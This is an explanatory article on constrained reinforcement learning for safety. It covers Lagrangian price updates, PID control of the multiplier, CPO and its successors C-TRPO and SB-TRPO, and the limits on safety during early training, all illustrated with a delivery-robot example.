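A neural network can't represent every policy exactly. For networks that can approximate any policy to within an error ε, Paternain and colleagues bound the duality gap by a multiple of ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε at γ = 0.99. They acknowledge that most networks in use don't meet this condition, because they output only the mean of a distribution over actions and sometimes its variance. In a grid world with a safe and an unsafe bridge, they found that the gap practically vanished when they computed the best policy exactly for each value of the Lagrange multiplier. The gap shrank more slowly when they took one learning step per multiplier value, and it was larger for coarser policies.

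The result also assumes a single environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the policy must cope with a range of possible environments and the gap is no longer zero. The gap disappears when the range shrinks to one environment.

### Is a constraint only a penalty with the right weight?

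Paternain and colleagues describe the constrained and penalised problems as equivalent, in the sense that both trace out the same trade-offs. When there is no duality gap, this description can make a constraint seem to be just a penalty with weight λ*.

Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the mistaken belief that any policy that is optimal at λ* also solves the constrained problem. In the delivery robot example, every policy scores the same at λ*, as with a fixed penalty of 20, including the one that always takes the short route. An ordinary decision problem always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise, so an algorithm that solves the problem at λ* may well return one. If the constrained problem can only be solved by randomising, that policy is wrong even though λ* is correct.

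He compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who picks each move with probability 1/3, every strategy breaks even on average. But if the opponent can adapt, only picking each move with probability 1/3 guarantees breaking even on average. Similarly, p = 1/3 is the robot's only policy that keeps L at 6 for every value of the Lagrange multiplier.

The four authors of the zero-gap theorem took up the problem themselves two years later. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that patrols three places. From R0 it can go to R1 or R2, and from either of those it can stay or go back to R0. It must spend at least a third of its time in R1 and a third in R2, and otherwise as much as possible in R0. Tossing a coin at every step solves the problem. Now replace the two requirements with bonuses λ₁ and λ₂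 for each step in R1 and R2, where a step in R0 earns 1:

- If both bonuses are below 1, the agent spends half its time in R0, which leaves too little for the other two.
- If the larger bonus is above 1, the agent stays in that place for ever.
- If both are exactly 1, every policy earns the same, so the reward gives no help in finding the right one.

Zero duality gap therefore means that the optimal Lagrange multiplier gives the correct value of the return. It also gives the correct policy if only one policy is optimal at that multiplier. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows more generally that some goals in a class that includes CMDPs cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the state and action and stays the same over time.

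How much this matters depends on the task. With one limit, there is an optimal policy that randomises in at most one state. If the agent seldom visits that state, its choice among the tied actions there makes little difference. The delivery robot has only one decision to make, so its choice leads to either no collisions or three times the permitted number.

### Updating the price

Primal-dual methods keep changing the price during training. After estimating the cost return of the current policy, they apply

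λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C(π) − d))

where α is a step size. If the policy exceeds the limit, the price goes up. If it is well within the limit, the price comes down, but never below zero. According to *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025), Lagrangian methods dominate safe reinforcement learning among algorithms that don't learn a model of the environment. They are easy to build, since the same loop fits around most standard algorithms, and *SGPC* (2026) lists SAC-Lag, TD3-Lag and PPO-Lag as examples.

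A well-known version is Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO), which Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor presented in 2019. ICLR Blogposts' *Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains the algorithm and reproduces one of its experiments. RCPO uses the penalised reward r − λc to train both an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, a second network that estimates future return. The limit can apply to a quantity other than a discounted sum of costs, such as an average over time. The algorithm checks that quantity against the limit and uses the discounted penalty only to guide the policy towards meeting the limit.

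The experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with a limit on the average torque in its motors. After a million training steps, the agent with an adjustable penalty weight λ walked forward within the limit. With λ fixed at 10 or 100, the agent applied no torque and did not move. With λ fixed at 0 or 0.00001, it moved but took fast steps that made it stumble.

The reproduction also shows how poorly a penalty weight transfers between learning algorithms, whereas a torque limit means the same thing under either one. In the original paper, a λ of 0.1 was enough to bring the reward down to −0.4. In the reproduction, which used the same robot but a different algorithm, a λ of 1.0 still left a reward of about 1,500.

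### Meeting the limit by taking turns

Suppose the delivery robot starts with λ = 0 and α = 10, and switches to the best policy for the current price after every update. At first it always takes the short route, which is 0.2 over the limit, so each update adds 2 to the price. The price reaches 20 after ten updates. (All the policies up to then have three times the permitted collision risk, which is the harm done while the multiplier rises.) From there the robot goes through a cycle, if it breaks the tie at 20 in favour of the short route:

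| Price | Route | Expected collisions | Return | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | short | 0.3 | 10 | 22 |
| 22 | long | 0 | 4 | 21 |
| 21 | long | 0 | 4 | 20 |

Over each cycle, the robot averages 0.1 collisions and a return of 6, the same as the best feasible policy, but it never uses that policy. One policy in three exceeds the collision limit, and the two cautious ones offset the excess. Weak measures of violation don't detect this cancellation. A smaller step size wouldn't help. With α = 1, the robot would go through the same cycle with the multiplier closer to 20, and it would take 100 updates to get there.

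Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that this behaviour is typical of the method. If an agent keeps updating its multipliers and always follows the best policy for their current values, it meets its requirements in the long-run average with probability 1, and its average reward falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to α. They stress that one cannot stop the process at an arbitrary point and keep the policy. Stopping the delivery robot's training leaves a robot that either always takes the short route or never takes it.

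One remedy is to save all the policies from training and draw one at random for each episode. Over a long run, this brings the robot's chance of taking the short route to 1/3. With large neural networks, storing every policy is impractical, and averaging the networks' parameters isn't the same as averaging what the policies do. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead make the multipliers an input to the policy and keep updating them after training. Each multiplier then records how far the agent has fallen behind on its requirement. In their test, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and it did so in all 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

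Switching behaviour every few episodes does little harm if only the average matters, and for the delivery robot it works as well as tossing a weighted coin. The switches can be much further apart when the policy has to relearn its behaviour each time. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran a standard primal-dual method on the three-place patrol, one multiplier crossed its threshold at about rollout 382,000, but the policy didn't switch until about rollout 390,000. The averages still came out right, but if the requirement had been a limit on collisions, anyone near the robot during those 8,000 rollouts would have faced an unsafe policy.

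Theorists often assume that either the policy or the Lagrange multiplier changes much more slowly than the other. RCPO updates the multiplier more slowly. Szepesvári argues that the policy should be the slower one, since only the slower variable settles. In a simulated problem with one state and two actions, the policy converged when the multiplier changed faster than the policy, and kept swinging between its extremes when the multiplier changed more slowly. He concedes that even the better arrangement oscillated and converged slowly, and that he hadn't seen a complete proof for it. The RCPO reproduction also updated the multiplier faster, because the multiplier needed a higher learning rate than the policy to have enough effect. This still worked, but one task isn't enough to settle which arrangement is better.

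### Faster control of the price

Most neural network policies change gradually, which leads to a second kind of oscillation. Suppose training moves the delivery robot's p in small steps, up when the Lagrange multiplier is below 20 and down when it is above 20. If p starts above 1/3, the multiplier rises. Once it passes 20, p begins to fall, but the multiplier keeps rising until p reaches 1/3, the robot's limit. Because the multiplier is then at its peak, p continues to fall far below 1/3, and the same process happens in reverse.

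Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this pattern from control engineering. The usual update adds up all past violations, which engineers call integral control, and integral control on its own tends to respond late. In their experiments the price lagged the cost by a quarter of a cycle, as it does for the robot. They added two terms. With e for the current excess J_C − d, the price becomes

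λ = max(0, K_P × e + K_I × (sum of all past e) + K_D × (latest change in e))

The K's are constants that the designer chooses. The first term is proportional to the current violation, so the multiplier rises and falls as soon as costs do. The last term responds to the trend in costs before they reach the limit. For the delivery robot, the proportional term alone ends the cycle if the steps are small. It raises the multiplier when p is above 1/3, which pushes p back down, and does the opposite when p is below 1/3. The robot then settles at p = 1/3, which no fixed multiplier could make it do.

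In a Safety Gym task where a four-legged robot presses buttons under a cost limit of 200, the standard method oscillated, while the PID version damped the swings and kept to the limit. Stooke and colleagues also report that the PID version controlled costs better across their other experiments and was less sensitive to settings.

The integral term can still grow too fast. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) points out that it grows very quickly when the limit is tight and the first policy is unsafe, and replaces the sum with a running average in which old violations fade. But if the cost stays exactly at the limit, the running average falls to zero, and the multiplier falls with it. A robot that needs a multiplier of 20 to keep its cost at the limit could then settle only at a cost somewhat above it. The multiplier's starting value also matters.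 In one simulated task, *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (2024) found that starting at zero led to significant violations, which a well-chosen starting value avoided.

More recent work suggests that PID control has reduced the problem without solving it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, say that classical and PID Lagrangian methods still oscillate and often break the limit. Their alternative controller estimates disturbances and compensates for them, and they report up to 74% fewer violations and up to 89% smaller ones. These are best cases, so typical gains may be much smaller. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the results of these methods depend crucially on the multiplier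 λ. Even with automatic updates, the designer must choose how λ changes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the policy breaks the limit if λ reacts too slowly and becomes overcautious if λ reacts too strongly.

### The case for constraints, and the specification problem

Ray and colleagues prefer constraints to penalties for two reasons. Engineers normally make a system safe by keeping it away from hazards, which a limit expresses directly. With a penalty, the designer also cannot check before training which weight will produce the required level of safety. The right weight changes with the collision probability, as in the delivery robot example, and doubles if the designer doubles all the rewards. The limit stays the same in both cases, and the update moves the multiplier towards the new weight automatically.

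They also argue that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which reducing cost further does not make the system meaningfully safer. The cost limit marks that point, and a fixed penalty has no equivalent.

Their remaining argument is that a fixed trade-off does nothing about safety during training. They write that stating safety as a constraint, and exploring in a way that satisfies it, would solve this too. That claim depends mostly on the exploration, since the delivery robot had a correctly stated limit from the start and still broke it with each of its first ten policies.

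A more basic objection is that whoever writes the cost function can get it wrong just as easily as a reward. Ray and colleagues take this seriously, describing the worry that constrained reinforcement learning is "simply moving the alignment problem around", where alignment means getting an agent to do what its user intends. If the delivery robot's sensor registers only hard impacts, a policy that brushes past pedestrians at speed has a measured cost of zero, well within the limit.

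Ray and colleagues reply that constraints can be combined with methods that learn from human judgements, since a technique that learns a reward function from human data can also learn a cost function. They conjecture that separating the "do"s from the "don't"s would make safety requirements easier to learn and to transfer to new tasks. A robot that switches from assembling widgets to assembling something else may need a new reward, but it can keep the same cost for hitting a person.

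The point about new tasks is plausible, and it favours separate costs over a single penalised reward, which mixes safety with the task. But Ray and colleagues offer it as a conjecture, based on the general observation that algorithms learn more efficiently when they can exploit a problem's structure. It also doesn't fully answer the objection, because a cost function reused for every task has the same mistakes in each one. If it lets a robot brush past pedestrians while delivering parcels, the robot may also do so in its next job.

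## How does Constrained Policy Optimization update a policy, and what does it guarantee?

A primal-dual method increases the penalty for harm only after its policy has exceeded the limit. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, tries to keep the policy within the limit by predicting the cost return of a new policy before the agent uses it. At each update, it selects the policy with the highest predicted return among those that are close to the current policy and have a predicted cost return within the limit. Its safety therefore depends on how accurate the predictions are.

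### Predicting a policy's cost before running it

The agent only has data from its current policy π. It could measure the cost of a candidate policy π′ by running it, but then any harm would already be done. CPO uses the cost advantage A_C(s, a) instead. This is the extra future cost the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then goes back to following π, compared with following π all along. An exact formula links cost advantages to the cost return of the new policy:

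J_C(π′) = J_C(π) + (average of A_C(s, a)) / (1 − γ)

The average is over the states that π′ visits and the actions it chooses there. The states π′ would visit are unknown, so CPO averages over the states that π visited, which are in the data. The result is a surrogate, an estimate used in place of the true cost return.

An example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a delivery robot makes two choices on each trip. It enters an alley with probability q and, once there, hurries with probability v. It has a collision whenever it hurries in the alley and never otherwise, so the expected number of collisions per trip is qv. At the moment q and v are both 0.1, which gives 0.01 collisions. A candidate policy raises both to 0.5. Ignoring discounting, the surrogate adds up the effects of the two changes separately:

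- The robot enters the alley 0.4 more often, at the old collision risk of 0.1, which adds 0.04.
- It hurries 0.4 more often, in an alley that it used to enter on 0.1 of its trips, which also adds 0.04.

The predicted cost return is 0.09, just within the limit of 0.1, but the true cost return is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The surrogate is too low by 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 because it leaves out the combined effect of the robot visiting the place more and hurrying more there. If q and v had each risen by only 0.05, the error would have been 0.0025.

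So the prediction is good for small changes and poor for large ones. Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on the error that holds for any two policies:

J_C(π′) ≤ surrogate + [2γε / (1 − γ)²] × D

D measures how much the two policies differ, averaged over the states that π visits. With two actions, the difference in a state is the change in the probability of either action. ε is the largest change in expected cost, in any state, from taking one step with the new policy and then returning to the old one. Earlier bounds of this kind used the largest difference between the policies in any state. The average is smaller, and the agent can estimate it from its data.

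### Two updates, only one of them safe

The CPO paper contains two different updates, and much of the confusion about what CPO guarantees comes from mixing them up.

The theoretical update adds the error term to the predicted cost and requires the total to stay within the limit d. If the starting policy is feasible, every later policy is too. The update always has a solution because the agent can keep its current policy, for which the error term is zero. The return never falls, because the update subtracts a similar error term from the predicted return.

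However, this update takes tiny steps. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the factor in front of D is 19,800. Suppose the current policy is a full unit of cost below its limit, and a change would leave the predicted cost as it was. D still can't exceed 1/19,800, which is an average change in probability of 0.005 percentage points. Going from 50% to 57% in every state would take about 1,400 updates. (This overstates the problem somewhat, because ε shrinks as the new policy gets closer to the old one. But ε depends on the new policy, so the algorithm doesn't know it in advance.)

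The practical update, which is what people normally mean by CPO, leaves out the error term. It requires only that the surrogate be within the limit and that the new policy lie in a trust region around the current one. The average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, another measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, must be at most δ. With δ = 0.01, the value in all the original experiments, the average change in probability can be as large as 0.07, so the robot's probability of choosing an action could go from 50% to 57% in one update. The policy can change even more in a state that the robot seldom visits. The alley robot enters the alley on only one trip in ten, so it could raise v from 0.1 to about 0.26 in one update if q stayed the same.

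Achiam and colleagues also bound how far the practical update can exceed the limit:

J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) × γε / (1 − γ)²

For δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the excess is 0.141 × 0.99 / 0.0001, or about 1,400. But a cost of 0 or 1 per step, discounted at 0.99, can't add up to more than 100, even if every step is unsafe. The bound is therefore too loose to be informative in this case, and would be informative only if ε were below about 0.07. The original experiments used γ = 0.995, which raises the excess to about 5,600 and the maximum possible cost to 200.

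Even when the bound is this loose, CPO may exceed its limit only slightly. Suppose the alley robot has q = v = 0.3, and so 0.09 expected collisions. With a limit of 0.1, CPO would let each probability rise by 1/60, which brings the surrogate to exactly 0.1. The true figure is then about 0.1003, slightly over the limit even though all the estimates were perfect. In practice, errors in the estimates are likely to matter more.

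Achiam and colleagues claim that their method nearly satisfies the constraints, but in places they also say it guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training. The stronger claim is true of the theoretical update if it starts from a policy that satisfies the constraints, but they tested the practical algorithm. This difference may explain why Wachi and colleagues credit CPO with no guarantee.

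### How CPO calculates a step

A neural network policy has thousands of parameters, so even the practical update is too hard to solve exactly. CPO simplifies it by treating the return and the cost return as straight-line functions of the parameters and the KL divergence as a quadratic one:

maximise g·x subject to c + b·x ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ

Here x is the change in the parameters, while g and b are the gradients of the return and the cost return, which show how fast each rises as the parameters change. The number c is the current excess, J_C(π) − d, which is negative when the policy is within its limit. The matrix H describes how quickly the KL divergence grows in each direction. When a permitted step exists, the best one has the form

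x = (1/η) H⁻¹(g − λb)

The multiplier λ is the weight on cost, as in a Lagrangian method, and η sets the length of the step. CPO finds both by solving the dual problem, which has one variable for each limit and one for the trust region, however many parameters the policy has. With a single limit, a formula gives the solution. H is too large to invert, so CPO uses conjugate gradients, a standard iterative method, to approximate the products that involve its inverse.

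A Lagrangian method adjusts λ gradually from one update to the next, whereas CPO recalculates it from scratch at each update. A policy with just two parameters illustrates the difference. Raising either parameter by 1 adds 1 to the return, but raising the first also adds 1 to the cost return. The trust region is a circle of radius 1.

| Current excess, c | Step in the two parameters | Price, λ | Change in return | Predicted excess after the step |
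|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | +0.71, +0.71 | 0 | +1.41 | −0.09 |
| −0.5 | +0.50, +0.87 | 0.42 | +1.37 | 0 |
| 0 | 0, +1 | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.50, +0.87 | 1.58 | +0.37 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −1, 0 (recovery) | none | −1 | 0.5 |

When c is −0.8, the best step for the return stays within the limit, so the multiplier on the constraint is zero. When c is 0.5, the policy is over its limit, but one step is enough to bring it back and still raise the return. The multiplier rises immediately as the excess grows, without the lag that makes Lagrangian methods oscillate.

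In the last row, the policy is so far over the limit that no step inside the trust region can bring it back under. CPO then takes a recovery step, which lowers the cost as much as the trust region allows, regardless of the effect on return. Here the policy loses 1 unit of return and is still 0.5 over the limit, so it needs another update. In the original experiments, the agent collected 50,000 or 100,000 steps of data with each policy before updating it, so each extra recovery update meant another batch of steps with a policy that was over the limit.

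The straight-line and quadratic approximations can be wrong, so before taking the calculated step, CPO checks it against the surrogate and the KL divergence, both estimated from the data, and shortens it until it passes. This procedure, called a line search, catches errors from the approximations, but not errors in the surrogate itself or errors caused by an unrepresentative batch of data.

Achiam and colleagues therefore added a safety margin, which they call cost shaping. As in their fixed-penalty tests, they added to the cost a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon (within 5 steps for the simplest robot and 20 for the others), and they applied the limit to the sum. Because the sum is never lower than the true cost, a policy that keeps the sum within the limit also keeps the true cost within it. The extra term also gives the agent some warning, whereas the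 true cost is zero until the agent enters an unsafe state.

### The original experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two simulated tasks. Circle, which they also used in their fixed-penalty tests, assigns a cost of 1 for each step outside a strip through the middle of the circle. For the four-legged "ant", the circle has a radius of 10 and the strip is 6 across, so the robot can't follow most of the circle without leaving the strip. In Gather, the robot earns 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb. They trained a point mass and the ant on both tasks and a humanoid on Circle only, with 5 random seeds for the point mass and 10 for the others. The limits on the cost return ranged from 0.1 for the point mass in Gather to 10 for the ant and the humanoid in Circle.

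The experiments compared CPO with a primal-dual method that used the same kind of trust region, so the main difference was how each method set the multiplier λ. CPO kept the cost close to the limit in all five cases, and almost exactly at it with the point mass. The primal-dual method usually ended with a feasible policy, but during training it exceeded the limit or was too cautious, with a late spike in cost for the ant in Circle. Starting λ at 1,000 instead of 0 kept the point mass within the limit but could greatly reduce the return. TRPO, which has no cost limit, learned infeasible policies on every task, so the limits did restrict what the robots could do.

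These results support the claim that CPO nearly satisfies its constraints, with some reservations. Except for the point mass in Gather, the main comparison shows the shaped cost, which the algorithm was limiting, and not the true cost. In a separate comparison on the true cost, shaping compensated for nearly all of CPO's approximation error, and CPO stayed close to the limit even without shaping.

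The comparison with the primal-dual method also depends on tuning. Achiam and colleagues tried two learning rates for the multiplier, 0.001 and 0.01, and reported the better one. They see it as an advantage that CPO has no such rate to choose. But CPO also needed some trial and error. With the ant and the humanoid, it overestimated the cost gradient and took unsafe steps unless its estimates of the cost advantage gave less weight to distant time steps. They tried three values to find a suitable setting.

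CPO's lead author later turned to other methods. In *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) recounts that the Safety Gym benchmark showed CPO's limits and led to the work on PID control of the Lagrange multiplier. Other researchers have kept the trust region but changed how the cost limit enters it.

### C-TRPO: a trust region that shrinks near the limit

In CPO, the limit has no effect until a step would reach it. In the two-parameter example, a policy with a margin of 0.8 took the same step as it would have taken with no limit at all. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, argue that this, together with noisy cost estimates, makes CPO oscillate around the limit and overshoot it. (They also write that CPO satisfies the limit if it has unlimited data, but the alley robot with q = v = 0.3 is a counterexample, since it went slightly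 over with exact figures.)

Their algorithm, C-TRPO, changes the measure of distance between policies. Where CPO requires the KL divergence to be at most δ, C-TRPO requires

KL divergence + βB ≤ δ

B is a barrier term that grows as the predicted cost gets closer to the limit, and β sets its strength. Write m for the current margin, d − J_C(π), and a for the predicted rise in cost. In the version that Milosevic and colleagues tested,

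B = a − (m − a) log(m / (m − a))

A step that would take the predicted cost over the limit counts as infinitely far away. With β = 1 and δ = 0.01, as a rough guide, the largest rise that the barrier allows in one update is:

- 0.14 for a margin of 1
- 0.04 for a margin of 0.1
- 0.01 for a margin of 0.01

CPO could use up the whole margin in each case if its trust region reached that far. C-TRPO uses only part of a large margin at a time, so it has more chances to correct its estimates before it reaches the limit. It can still use all of a very small margin, because its barrier never rises above m for a step within the limit. The logarithmic barrier that Milosevic and colleagues also describe would rise without bound.

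C-TRPO would never leave the feasible set if it started from a feasible policy and knew the true cost return of every candidate policy, but it has to use the same surrogate as CPO. Its worst-case bound has the same form as CPO's, except that it excludes the part of δ taken up by the barrier. In the earlier example, the barrier would have to take up more than 99% of δ to bring the excess of 1,400 below 100.

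Milosevic and colleagues also prove that a feasible policy stays feasible when the updates are infinitely small. The proof assumes exact gradients, finitely many states and actions, and a policy that can represent any behaviour. Real training takes larger steps based on noisy estimates, so C-TRPO still needs a recovery step. If the policy exceeds the cost limit, C-TRPO lowers the cost to 80% of the limit and only then resumes maximising reward.

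They trained C-TRPO and nine other algorithms on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a maintained and extended version of Safety Gym, with five runs of 10 million steps per task. Four of the tasks penalise running too fast, and the other four involve steering around hazards or staying within bounds. Their measure of safety during training is the strong violation, with one term per update:

| Task | CPO | C-TRPO |
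|---|---|---|
| AntVelocity | 1,324 | 244 |
| HalfCheetahVelocity | 1,142 | 105 |
| HopperVelocity | 3,568 | 1,056 |
| HumanoidVelocity | 117 | 186 |
| RacecarCircle | 2,247 | 1,466 |
| PointGoal | 2,532 | 2,460 |
| PointPush | 2,701 | 2,626 |
| CarButton | 6,067 | 6,300 |

C-TRPO cut the violation by 70% or more on three of the speed tasks and by about a third on RacecarCircle, with returns similar to CPO's. On the last three tasks it made almost no difference, and its final policies had average costs of 27 to 37, above the benchmark's usual limit of 25. The increase on HumanoidVelocity was small compared with the variation between runs.

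This pattern probably arises because C-TRPO relies on accurate cost estimates, and a robot's speed is easier to predict than whether it will run into a hazard. When Milosevic and colleagues added noise to the cost estimates on AntVelocity, the violation increased. They also gave CPO the same 80% rule to check whether the rule explained the improvement. The rule made CPO safer, but C-TRPO without it still had a lower violation across the eight tasks.

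### SB-TRPO: a limit of zero

All these limits allow some harm. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that this makes no sense for catastrophic harm, such as a robot hitting a person, and set the limit at zero. CPO works poorly with a limit of zero. A policy with even a tiny probability of a harmful action has a cost return above zero, so much of CPO's training consists of recovery steps.

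Suppose the alley robot earns a reward for going through the alley without hurrying. The best safe policy is to enter the alley on every trip and never hurry. If the robot starts with q = v = 0.1 and a limit of zero, CPO only takes steps that lower the chance of a collision as much as possible. Entering the alley more often would raise that chance while v is above zero, so CPO never increases q. The robot becomes safer partly by avoiding the alley, and it never earns the reward on more than a tenth of its trips. Wagner and colleagues prove this for a problem with the same structure.

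At each update, their algorithm, SB-TRPO, calculates the largest cost reduction possible within the trust region and requires only a fixed share of it, 75% in their main experiments. It uses the remaining freedom to raise the return. Requiring 100% gives CPO again. In the last row of the two-parameter table, CPO lowered the cost by 1 and lost 1 unit of return. An ideal SB-TRPO step would change the parameters by −0.75 and +0.66, which lowers the cost by 0.75 and loses only 0.09 of return.

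The working version loses some of this advantage. Solving for the ideal step is numerically fragile in a large network, so Wagner and colleagues take a weighted average of the best step for the return and the best step for the cost. In the two-parameter example, this changes the parameters by −0.75 and +0.10 and lowers the return by 0.65.

They compared SB-TRPO with ten other algorithms on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks, setting the limit at zero for all of them and training for 20 million steps with five seeds. SB-TRPO earned a positive average reward on all seven tasks, while CPO and C-TRPO did so on only two each. The improvement often came at the expense of safety. On Point Goal, where a simple robot has to reach a series of targets among hazards, the results at the end of training were:

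| Algorithm | Average reward | Average cost | Episodes with no unsafe step |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |
| C-TRPO | −2.5 | 8.7 | 88% |

None of these policies would be fit for use if a single unsafe step were catastrophic. SB-TRPO's policy takes at least one unsafe step in about a third of episodes. The other two do so in about one in seven or eight, but they fail at the task. SB-TRPO comes much closer to its aim on easier tasks. In Car Circle, 99% of episodes had no unsafe step with both SB-TRPO and CPO, but SB-TRPO earned an average reward of 7.5, compared with 0.96 for CPO.

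Wagner and colleagues raised the cost limit to 15 for the other algorithms. On the easier tasks, these algorithms became much less safe, and their reward increased little. On the harder tasks, their reward rose modestly and safety clearly worsened. Lagrangian methods have a separate problem when the limit is zero. No policy can have a cost below zero, so the multiplier can never decrease, and if it starts too high, the agent stays overcautious.

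The guarantees for SB-TRPO don't require a feasible starting policy, unlike those for the theoretical CPO update and for C-TRPO. Wagner and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions and exact updates, the cost never rises from one update to the next and tends towards the lowest achievable level, while the return tends towards the best possible at that cost. But the proof doesn't limit how much harm the agent does before it reaches that level. They leave safety during training outside the scope of their work because they assume the agent trains in a simulator or another setting where its mistakes can do no real damage.

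## Why can the early phase be unsafe under both approaches?

With either a penalty or a cost limit, an untrained agent cannot yet distinguish harmful actions from safe ones. Better design can reduce the danger that comes from the details of particular algorithms, but some of the danger would remain with any algorithm.

### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose the delivery robot has to choose between two routes, A and B, that look equally good. In one world, A carries a 0.3 probability of a collision and B is safe. In a second world, B carries that risk and A is safe, and everything else is the same. Before its first trip, a robot with no prior knowledge can't tell which world it is in, so it chooses A with the same probability, q, in both. Its chance of taking the dangerous route is q in the first world and 1 − q in the second. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more.

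The size of the penalty makes no difference, because the robot hasn't received one yet. A cost limit doesn't help either. If the robot chooses by tossing a coin, it has 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 expected collisions in both worlds, and any other q raises that number in one of them. No first policy can therefore meet a limit of 0.1 in both worlds. The coin toss would meet it in both if the dangerous route had a collision probability of 0.2 or less. The problem is worse when fewer routes are safe. If only one of ten routes is safe, there is always a world in which the robot's first choice is dangerous with probability 0.9 or more.

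This argument rules out a guarantee of safety in every possible world, but a particular robot may still avoid harm by picking the safe route by luck. The argument also applies only to the first choice. If the robot knew that exactly one route was dangerous, it could stay on A until its first collision and then switch to B for good, so it would never have more than one collision.

Some mistakes can't be undone. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, describe a "Heaven or Hell" problem in which one action leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever. An untried action could lead to either outcome, so the agent can neither ignore it nor safely try it. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) shows that an agent certain to end up behaving optimally in any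 environment has to keep trying everything, so in a dangerous enough environment something eventually destroys or incapacitates it.

Plaut and colleagues group the ways around the problem by their assumptions. Many theorists assume that the agent can recover from any error, for instance because somebody resets it from time to time. This doesn't prevent the first mistake, but it makes it tolerable. Others assume that the agent knows the safety constraint or a safe policy beforehand. A few, including Plaut and colleagues, let the agent ask a mentor for help. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) likewise concludes that an agent can't guarantee safety on its own in fully general environments.

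If the robot knows that B is safe, it can set q to 0 and the argument no longer applies. This may take only a little knowledge. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and could buy either a tiger or a book about them. They need to know very little about tigers to see that the book is safer. More accurate knowledge can also speed up learning. In one experiment in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an agent that started with highly accurate beliefs about its environment almost never entered an unsafe state and approached the best policy faster than agents with other starting beliefs.

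### How many clean trials does it take?

An agent that starts without this knowledge has to get it from experience, which takes a long time when harm is rare. Suppose a policy does harm in exactly 1 trial in 1,000. The probability of n clean trials in a row is then

0.999ⁿ

This first drops below 5% at n = 2,995. After about 3,000 clean trials, a designer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that harm is rarer than 1 in 1,000. The confidence level means that a policy with a risk of 1 in 1,000 or more would produce such a clean record at most one time in twenty. As a rule of thumb, the number of clean trials needed is 3 divided by the risk:

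| Risk to rule out | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

The trials themselves can do harm. A policy with a risk of 1 in 1,000 would do harm three times on average in 3,000 trials, so the designer would often find out that the policy is too dangerous from accidents during the test. If exactly one accident happens, the designer needs about 4,740 trials in total, instead of 3,000, to claim with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 1,000.

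The calculation also assumes that the policy stays the same, but a learning agent changes its policy after every batch of data. Evidence about the old policy helps estimate the risk of a similar new one only if the designer can assume that a small change in the policy makes a small change in the risk. That assumption is a kind of prior knowledge, and it fails if the robot turns into a street it has never tried.

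### Learning about harm by doing it

A fixed penalty applies from the first episode, but it doesn't affect what the agent learns until the agent has an accident. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that current algorithms learn about bad states only by visiting them, although an agent in the real world must avoid some mistakes without any training examples. If the delivery robot loses 100 points per collision, it still takes an average of 3.3 trips on the short route to have its first collision. Each clean trip before that earns 10 points instead of 4, so the robot usually starts by learning to prefer the short route.

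A single accident may also not be enough to teach an agent to avoid harm. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained agents on the video games Pong and Road Runner with a penalty for harmful moves larger than all the reward an agent could earn in an episode. The rate of harm didn't fall to zero in either game. In Pong, they attributed this to the agent avoiding harmful moves for a while, forgetting what it had learned about them, and having to make them again to relearn it.

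Ray and colleagues consider this a basic limit of standard model-free methods (those that learn no model of their environment) when they have no replay buffer, which is a store of past experience for later updates. Such methods "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them", because they estimate the effect of each action from the latest batch of data and then discard it. Once the delivery robot almost always takes the long route, a batch of 100 trips may contain no trips on the short route, and so no evidence that it is dangerous. If an update happens to make the short route more likely, the robot learns of the danger again only when it has another collision.

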